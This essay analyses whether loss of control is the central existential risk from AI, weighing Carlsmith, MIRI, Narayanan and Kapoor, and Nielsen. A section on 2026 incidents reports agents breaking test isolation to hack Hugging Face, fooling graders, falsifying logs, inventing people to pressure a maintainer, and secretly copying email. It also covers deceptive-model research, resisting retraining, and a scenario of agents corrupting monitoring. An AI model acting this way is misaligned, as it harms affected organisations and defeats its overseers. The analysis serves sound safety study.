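# Is loss of control over superintelligence the central existential risk from AI?

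## What the question asks

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers have described several ways this could happen. The best known is loss of control, in which people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, it pursues aims they never intended, and they cannot stop it. Some people who take existential risk just as seriously think loss of control is the wrong danger to focus on. The physicist Michael Nielsen has put this view most directly, arguing in essays from 2025 and 2026 that the deeper problem is the power such machines would give to anyone who directs them. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because neither "loss of control" nor "central" has a settled meaning.

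### Existential risk, superintelligence, misuse

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover from either. The definition does include some outcomes in which humanity survives, such as a repressive world government so stable that it never falls. Most scholars accept a broad definition of this kind. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who reserves the term for extinction.

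A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and can act in the world. (Bostrom's own definition, from a book of 2014, covers only the intellectual part. The ability to act matters here because a brilliant machine with no way to affect anything would threaten nobody.)

Technical alignment is work on AI systems themselves to make them do what their developers or users intend. Researchers call a system misaligned if it tends to act against human intentions, though whose intentions they mean varies. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of a survey to which 96 experts contributed, allows for the intentions of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that helps its user make a plague is aligned with the user but badly misaligned with everyone else. This is an example of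 misuse, which is harm that people cause on purpose with AI systems that obey them. Aligning a system with its user does nothing to prevent misuse, but aligning it with a developer who wants it to refuse might, unless the developer is the one planning the harm.

### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the outcome must be. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the survey's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this older wording left it unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but very costly count as loss of control, and the new wording includes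 them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes the risk much more broadly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European wording but not under the Safety Report's, because people regained control without much trouble.

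Only severe loss of control matters for a question about existential risk. In such cases, humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, and have little or no prospect of recovering that ability. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the second edition's definition and adds that permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though the likely results range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would last indefinitely. Bengio draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

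The scenarios researchers have described show the same spread. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of those ended in human extinction, and the other eight in outcomes such as engineered pandemics, war or failures of critical infrastructure. The proportion means little, because the economic damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate and the researchers excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain to assess. Still, a good part of the literature on loss of control concerns events that humanity would survive.

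Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems defeat human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, humans lose oversight even though the systems don't resist it. People hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition with rivals pushes them to delegate more than they would like. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active form and treat some related concerns under risks to human autonomy. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, is passive. A rogue superintelligence, which pursues its own goals against human wishes, is the most extreme case of the active form.

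Active loss of control can also be deliberate. Bengio considers a single person who tells a sufficiently capable system to resist all interference and ignore any later requests. That person might act out of malice, to protect the system's operation from outsiders, or from a sincere belief, which some AI researchers have expressed, that humanity ought to give way to superior machines. Such misuse would lead to loss of control. Most research has focused on unintentional loss of control, where a system undermines control although nobody asked it to, which is what people usually mean by a rogue machine.

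### How the rogue machine became the standard scenario

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 Alan Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes that passage in a timeline of early arguments. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good was hopeful about this. He opens the paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he says it would be the last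 invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In Bostrom's 2002 paper, the proviso fails. A "badly programmed superintelligence" is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom ranked the sudden routes to extinction roughly by probability, more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. This one came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. The paper also described other ways that advanced AI or related technologies could ruin the future. A small group might control the first superintelligence, choose its goals, and permanently impose the group's values on the world. A human mind copied into a computer might improve itself until it could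 dictate terms to everyone else. Evolutionary pressures in a later civilisation might gradually eliminate what people now value. In the small-group case, the machine does exactly as it is told, so concern about an obedient superintelligence is as old in this literature as concern about the modern rogue machine.

Two books then focused mainly on the control problem. Bostrom's 2014 book developed two theses he had set out two years earlier: that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as self-improvement. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a book defending the same concern. According to Vold and Harris, neither book lays the argument out explicitly as premises and conclusion. The intuition is that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent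 anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. A later definition of Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable" machine, not necessarily a superintelligent one, as Stix and colleagues note.

The subject reached the wider public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported its claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who fears a rogue superintelligence could sign it, and so could someone who fears that an obedient one will design weapons for a terrorist.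 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* puts more emphasis on danger from AI itself. It groups malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and separates them from the possibility that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

### Four meanings of "central"

People who agree on every definition so far could still mean any of at least four things when they call loss of control the central existential risk from AI.

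On the most literal reading, loss of control is central if it accounts for most of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Forecasts and expert surveys bear on this, but the shares are hard to assign because a single catastrophe can have several causes. Suppose one state uses obedient AI systems to design new weapons, a rival responds by handing its defences to a system nobody has tested properly, and this second system then resists shutdown. A forecaster could classify the result as misuse, an arms race or loss of control. The shares also depend on how broadly loss of control is defined. Anyone who counts the passive form will report a larger share than someone who counts only rogue machines, even if the two expect exactly the same future.

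Loss of control could instead be central in the sense that the other dangers are cases of it or grow out of it. Someone could argue, for example, that a race to build superintelligence is dangerous only because nobody could control what the winner builds. Nielsen takes the opposite view, that the rogue machine is one case of a more general danger from power. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which danger explains the other.

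One definition of "loss of control" would also make the root claim trivially true. Stix and colleagues describe an existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. If "loss of control" means that, every existential catastrophe is a case of it, even one caused by an asteroid, and the claim is empty. Control over the future therefore has to be kept separate from control over AI systems. If a sect asks an AI system for a virus, receives it and kills everyone, humanity has lost control over its future even though the system obeyed its users throughout.

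Funders and researchers deciding what to do next may care most about where another year of work would reduce the total risk the most. High probability is one reason to work on a problem, because there is more risk to remove, but the answer also depends on how many people already work on it, whether anyone knows how to make progress, and side effects, including the possibility that alignment research speeds up AI. We also can't infer how large scholars think a danger is from how much attention they give it. Vold and Harris call the control problem, arms races and weapons equally important, but they devote most of their chapter to the control problem because it is new with AI, while the other two have parallels in older technologies.

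In the fourth meaning, loss of control is central if it is the best way to make other people understand the risk. Whether it is depends on the audience, and the evidence would come from surveys and experiments on what people believe and do after they hear the scenario. A scenario's persuasiveness is separate from its likelihood, since a parliamentary committee can find a likely scenario absurd or be persuaded by an improbable one. The 2023 statement used pandemics and nuclear war as comparisons, neither of which requires a machine with aims of its own.

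An invented example shows how a risk can be central in one of these senses but not in another. A health official puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. Seven of those ten percentage points come from people who use obedient systems to make pathogens, two from a rogue superintelligence and one from everything else. She thinks governments already spend heavily on defence against pathogens, so a thousand more researchers there would reduce the seven points only to 6.9. She believes far fewer people work on control, and that the same thousand researchers would reduce the two points to 1.5. She therefore tells a foundation to fund work on control, since that would lower the total risk by 0.5 points rather than 0.1. She does not think that loss of control is the most probable cause of catastrophe, or that the danger from pathogens is a case of it, and she talks to legislators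 about pandemics because they have lived through one. A colleague could attribute eight of the ten points to a rogue superintelligence and still advise the foundation to spend elsewhere, believing that nobody knows how to reduce them.

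## The case for treating loss of control as the central danger

The argument for putting loss of control first rests on five claims. People will build AI agents more capable than themselves. Some of those agents will have goals that nobody intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the agents will try to get it. People will be unable to correct agents that are more capable than they are. The loss of control will be permanent. If all five claims are true, the danger is real and possibly large, but calling it central also requires a reason to rank it above other dangers.

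### Six premises, multiplied

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) puts a probability on every step of the argument, which makes it the easiest version to argue with. He considers only AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they plan with a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith worked on existential risk at the funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote the report, and he warns readers that this probably colours his judgement.

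He asks how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
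| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

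The third premise is less intuitive than the others. If unsafe systems look good enough to sell and take much less work to build than safe ones, somebody will probably release one. Safe systems could be hard to build without much harm following if the unsafe ones were obviously bad products. The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far below the $16 trillion that one estimate Carlsmith cites gives for Covid's cost to the United States.

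In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate above 10%. The list still has his old figures, but a modest change to them, treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four alone, raises the product to 9.9%. He doesn't claim much precision for these estimates. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

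Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can understate the risk. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the result. They may also estimate later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six. He would add a percentage point or two because the catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false.

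Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much stronger conclusion, which they state in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Around the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger written independently of the book. In it, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

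Six equally likely premises give a combined probability above 90% only if each is more than 98% likely. MIRI instead treats extinction as the default result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and asks what could prevent it. Carlsmith treats the world carrying on as the default, and asks what would have to go wrong. His figures also include the chance that people see smaller failures and react, whereas MIRI assumes for its figure that governments do too little. So part of the gap between 5% and 90% comes from asking different questions. The rest is mostly disagreement about whether people will get a chance to learn from mistakes.

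### What is supposed to make this danger different

We can't work out from Carlsmith's 5% estimate what share of the total risk comes from loss of control, because it leaves out catastrophes in which AI systems empower the wrong people, and he doesn't estimate those separately. The case for treating loss of control as the central danger therefore has to rest on features that other dangers lack.

One reason to treat loss of control as the central danger is that a power-seeking AI would resist attempts to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or evade the clean-up crew. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer because they replicate, but they don't plan. A power-seeking AI would respond to each attempt to stop it, perhaps more intelligently than the people making the attempt. This is why Carlsmith singles out power-seeking among the ways AI systems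 can go wrong. A system that doesn't try to gain or keep power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight back when people intervene, so it is hard to see why they would fail to contain it.

Deterrence might also fail. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to strike back at, and on that party having something to lose. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system may have no "return address". It could keep copies of itself in many places, and a biological weapon that killed its opponents wouldn't harm it. He adds that humans would have advantages too, such as a world infrastructure that exists mainly to serve them.

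Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI argues that many alignment problems won't appear until a system is capable enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on what it calls the "first critical try", with no second attempt.

These features distinguish a rogue agent from an industrial accident much better than from misuse. A government or terrorist group with obedient AI systems also watches its opponents and changes its plans. Attackers who are willing to die are hard to deter, and the first release of a bad enough pathogen might leave nobody to make a second attempt at defense. The remaining difference is that a rogue superintelligence might be more capable than all its opponents combined. A human attacker with an obedient system would usually face other people with comparable systems, but a superintelligence far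 ahead of its rivals might not. (Some people rank loss of control first for another reason, that an aligned superintelligence could deal with the other dangers.) How distinctive the danger is therefore depends on how far ahead a rogue system could get, and the best objections concern this question too.

### Whether anyone will build such agents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish new AI methods from the products people build with them and from organisations' slow adoption of those products. A program can learn chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of trial and error because each round had to be safe enough for real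 roads. They think AI will do a gradually growing share of AI research, and consider this more likely than AI suddenly starting to improve itself without limit. A later paper they co-wrote, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

This objection weakens MIRI's case more than Carlsmith's. MIRI expects the feedback loop of self-improvement that Good described, and much of its pessimism about second chances depends on that loop. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the loop and allows until 2070, so his premises could still come true through several decades of slow progress.

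Views on how capable agents are have also shifted somewhat. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system for about $900. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, criticised the claim because Google had not released the instructions, code or logs. They still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task with little or no human help.

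Another objection is that the economy might not need agents. Carlsmith gives this a 20% chance, because collections of specialised tools, none of which plans or understands its situation, could do most of the work. MIRI replies that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires in the human sense but finds a new route to checkmate whenever an opponent blocks the old one. A system that could run a large engineering project would also have to keep finding ways around obstacles.

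That seems right about the project itself, but it is less clear whether the persistence would extend to anything outside it. Stockfish, the chess engine, has never resisted being closed, but it couldn't, because it has no model of anything beyond the board. This is why Carlsmith specifies systems that understand power as well as plan.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers write the procedure that trains an AI system, but they largely can't read the workings of the network it produces. MIRI divides the resulting problem into outer alignment, which means picking a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. It compares training with natural selection, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them, among other things, a taste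 for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nutritious food, but it draws them to junk food now that they can make it.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that nobody was steering evolution. Carlsmith makes this point about a related argument, that humans should fear smarter machines as chimpanzees should have feared humans. Chimpanzees did nothing to shape the process that produced us, while developers control much of the process that produces AI systems. He thinks it plausible that training hard against any power-seeking the developers can observe would help a lot. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and companies to have good commercial and legal reasons to avoid systems they can't trust. He therefore gives his third premise a probability of only 40%.

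The usual reply is that training against bad behaviour might teach a system to hide it. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret when evaluators tested it, and reasoned, rather badly, about when to lie in order to be released. The experiment is evidence that a system can conceal an aim through testing. But because the researchers planted the secret themselves, it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such an aim. Carlsmith calls deception a "fairly specific behavior", because a system has no reason to fake good behaviour to get released unless it cares about what happens afterwards.

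But his third premise doesn't depend on deception. A company might release a system it doesn't fully trust because the system makes money, or because it expects a less careful rival to release one first.

### Power as a means

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, and the coffee-fetching machine is its standard illustration. MIRI extends the reasoning to changes of goal. If developers want to retrain an agent to pursue a different outcome, the agent judges the retraining by its current goal, and by that standard a future in which it pursues something else scores badly. Even without an instinct for survival, the agent therefore has a reason to resist retraining. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, because they help with nearly any aim.

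The weak point in the argument is the step from "power would help" to "the agent will try to take it". Nearly everyone would find a billion dollars useful, but very few people rob banks to get it. An agent has a reason to seize power only if it cares about outcomes far enough in the future for the power to help, and if it expects the attempt to succeed without unacceptable downsides. Training may also have made it unwilling to use the necessary methods. Carlsmith grants much of this, including that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly while it still gathers influence in ways they didn't intend.

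MIRI answers that developers can't just remove the tendency, because the persistence that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous. What counts as power-seeking in one context would be "good hustle" in another. That may be true of small acquisitions, such as getting access to one more server, but it doesn't follow that an agent which does this would also try to take over a country. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect some power-seeking, but doesn't establish how far it would go. The premise is easier to satisfy because Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some agents behave this way, not most, and the number in use might be very large.

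### Whether intelligence gives power

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would be powerful. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. They argue that modern humans, whose brains are almost the same as those of their distant ancestors, have far more power because of better knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI systems are more intelligent.

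Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry into two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to make powerful systems safe through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by never letting capable systems acquire dangerous power. They would borrow methods from computer security and safety engineering, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires, cutting it off automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and using simpler, more reliable systems to monitor more capable ones. They expect companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest. They note that among self-driving car firms, the careful Waymo prospered, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. Their analysis excludes military AI, which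 is a large omission.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that could prove their essay wrong. They predict that AI systems won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The claim about persuasion is narrower than it sounds, because they discount experiments in which an AI system persuades people to give a small bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Even an AI system that was extremely good at raising money for charity wouldn't refute them.

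*Monday AI Radar 19*, a newsletter, quotes a blunter version of the objection, "Intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence," and disagrees with it. It argues that a misaligned superintelligence couldn't kill everyone instantly but would eventually find a way. This assumes that the system stays free and ahead of its opponents for as long as it needs, which is the point in dispute.

A better reply, which Carlsmith makes, is that an AI system's main route to power could be peaceful. It might provide goods and services that people want, and they would keep giving it more access because access makes it more useful. Strict limits are expensive and reduce performance, so a firm that imposes them may lose business to one that doesn't. Another reply is that comparing AI systems to humans assisted by AI takes for granted that the assistants are on the humans' side. If several of the most capable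 systems have the same fault, the people trying to contain one of them can't rely on help from the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent, and they describe a future without it. Readers who agree have good reason to put Carlsmith's fifth premise well below 40%. But Narayanan and Kapoor write little in their essay about what to do if that view is wrong.

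In another essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to reorganise around AI. They rely instead on resilience, meaning defences spread across society, and argue against extraordinary measures such as restricting which models companies may release. The same should be true of rogue agents, which wouldn't have to wait either. If so, slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but the case against a takeover has to rest on how good the defences are.

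### Second chances

Carlsmith gives one of the stronger arguments against his own conclusion. He expects failures to grow in severity, with systems stealing money or manipulating people before any of them could disempower humanity. People would respond by recalling products, passing laws and signing agreements. High-profile accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and most of the world has not pursued human cloning. Carlsmith suspects that in 1950 he would have predicted many more nuclear weapons states than there are.

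He sees several ways for such corrections to fail. Capabilities might grow so fast that there is no time to learn. Competition might disadvantage those who prioritise safety. A misaligned system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after release, and act only when some other crisis made the attempt worth the risk. MIRI thinks people would learn the wrong lessons from small failures anyway, because fixes that work on weak systems change only their surface behaviour. The phrase "no second attempt" therefore applies only to the final failure in a series. That is more reassuring if the earlier failures closely resemble the final one.

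Fewer people dispute the last step, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The main objection is that very intelligent minds might converge on good values, so a future under their control would go well. Carlsmith is unpersuaded, arguing that a system programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win if you make it more intelligent. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

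### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The incident made it harder for critics to say, as they could for most of this argument's history, that nothing like loss of control had ever happened. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

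According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that, through an unintended flaw, had no solution. They tried to fool the program that graded them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack fell outside their assignment. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of the assignments agents gave each other. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

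These findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removals.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some of their developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every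 run within an hour of its first alert and has found no real-world harm.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that those three companies blamed testing environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them.

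These incidents are direct evidence that capable agents sometimes do things nobody wants in order to finish a task. Impossible tasks explain only part of this behavior, because AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The incidents also fit instrumental convergence on a small scale. Agents sought information, access and allies, and tried to hide what they were doing, though nobody had given them any of those aims. They also coordinated, which matters because Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems and doesn't require any one of them to be overwhelmingly powerful.

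We can't infer from these figures how common such behaviour is. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of a single agent's sustained effort. AISI is also unsure how far that agent believed its situation was fictional.

There is much less evidence of lasting goals. As far as anyone can tell, the agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score. Activity fell away after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. But METR investigator Ajeya Cotra, giving her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), reports that some agents helped the group with no benefit to their own task, even at the risk of failing it. The group's projects also outlasted individual agents. So something persisted beyond a single assignment, but only for days, and it was still about the test.

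The loss of control was also reversible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the company still controlled the machines they ran on. But the attack was over by 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity until 19 July, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An agent with the goal of copying itself elsewhere would have had most of a week to try.

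Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, from which they could corrupt the company's monitoring and then its future models. The percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows how long the scale is or whether progress along it is even. She also says that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, and the rest of her scenario depends on agents doing both.

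In November Stuart Russell told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That is true under a broad definition of loss of control, like the European Union's, but none of these events was severe. Days later OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was uncertain why the agent had written them.

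After outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase that month, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigations pointed to technical problems, including a router installation and a software bug, and International Business Times UK reports no evidence of malicious AI. The same article mentions an earlier warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would probably fall short of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and his fifth premise would also have to hold.

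Both sides can find support in how people handled these incidents. A cautious maintainer and routine security monitoring stopped the worst of what AISI's agents attempted, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun to monitor tests as they run, which is the kind of correction Carlsmith describes. But the missing precautions were fairly ordinary, and the organisations that lacked them were among those best placed to know they were needed. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the breach could have prompted an earlier response.

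## The case that the danger is the power, whoever holds it

The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 did things nobody had asked them to do. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a superintelligence that did exactly what its user asked could be just as dangerous. The user might be Vladimir Putin, for example, or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s. He therefore thinks that how much power a system confers, "either to its user, or to itself", matters much more than whether anyone is operating it.

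### Four premises and a conclusion

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) sets out the argument at length, and Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) restates it. He doesn't number his steps, but they come to this:

1. A deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike.
2. Superintelligence would greatly speed up the growth of that understanding.
3. Some of what it finds may be cheap, enormously destructive and hard to defend against.
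4. Safeguards inside one AI system don't stop other people from building systems without them.
5. So the danger exists whether or not any machine goes rogue.

The argument assumes that someone has already built a superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on how soon that happens. Unlike Carlsmith, Nielsen doesn't assign probabilities to the steps. He says only that he finds the discovery of simple, civilisation-ending technologies "both distressing and very likely".

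His main example of dual use is quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern molecular biology, materials science and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how physicists could have provided the benefits without making the bomb possible. In biology, he thinks of the link as a dial, because someone who learns to turn down a treatment's harmful side effects has often learned how to turn them up. He admits that this is only a heuristic, and that nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction, don't fit it. He thinks that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall is an empirical question about our universe. The premise requires only that good and bad uses are often too closely linked for anyone to discover one without the other.

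The premise about safeguards is a reply to people who expect a well-aligned system to refuse dangerous requests. Commercial systems often do refuse them, but armed forces are unlikely to accept such limits, as are many open-source developers and people who care most about finding the truth. Nielsen also argues that understanding reality gives developers a fixed target, whereas the line between safe and unsafe answers depends on social agreement, which shifts. He concludes that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones.

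Nielsen works through objections and replies using an imagined cult member who asks a superintelligence to help make and release a deadly pathogen. Leading members of Aum Shinrikyo did want to end the world, which answers the objection that nobody really does. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with serious scientific training, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes in the hope of bringing on the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. But this well-funded and technically able group fell far short of its aim, which suggests that mass killing is difficult. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

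He claims that control is not the fundamental issue. He stresses that he isn't predicting obedient machines, or simply worrying about misuse instead of rogue AI. He also believes that the rogue-machine scenario leads people to dismiss the risk and that alignment work speeds up AI, but the argument above could be sound even if both were false.

### Safe matches and fire codes

Nielsen points out that we deal with fire with fire-resistant materials, fire codes and smoke alarms, rather than with safeguards on matches. He calls work that makes the world outside a system safe "external alignment," and he thinks powerful AI will require a great deal of it.

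Protecting against fire is expensive, even after thousands of years of practice. Nielsen cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its GDP in 2014. That included $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses, or about five dollars spent on protection for every dollar lost.

Safety matches, which light only on a special surface, prevent some accidents but don't stop an arsonist. Safeguards in AI systems may turn out to be similar, useful against carelessness but weak against people determined to cause harm.

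Nielsen's side of the comparison also has a problem. Fire protection often fails, but a country can absorb $55 billion a year in fire losses because each fire stays within a limited area. Defences as good as fire codes would be far from adequate against a technology that could kill most of humanity in a single use.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The third premise is based on an idea from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

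Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and they couldn't have removed all the glass and metal. In his more hopeful scenario, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

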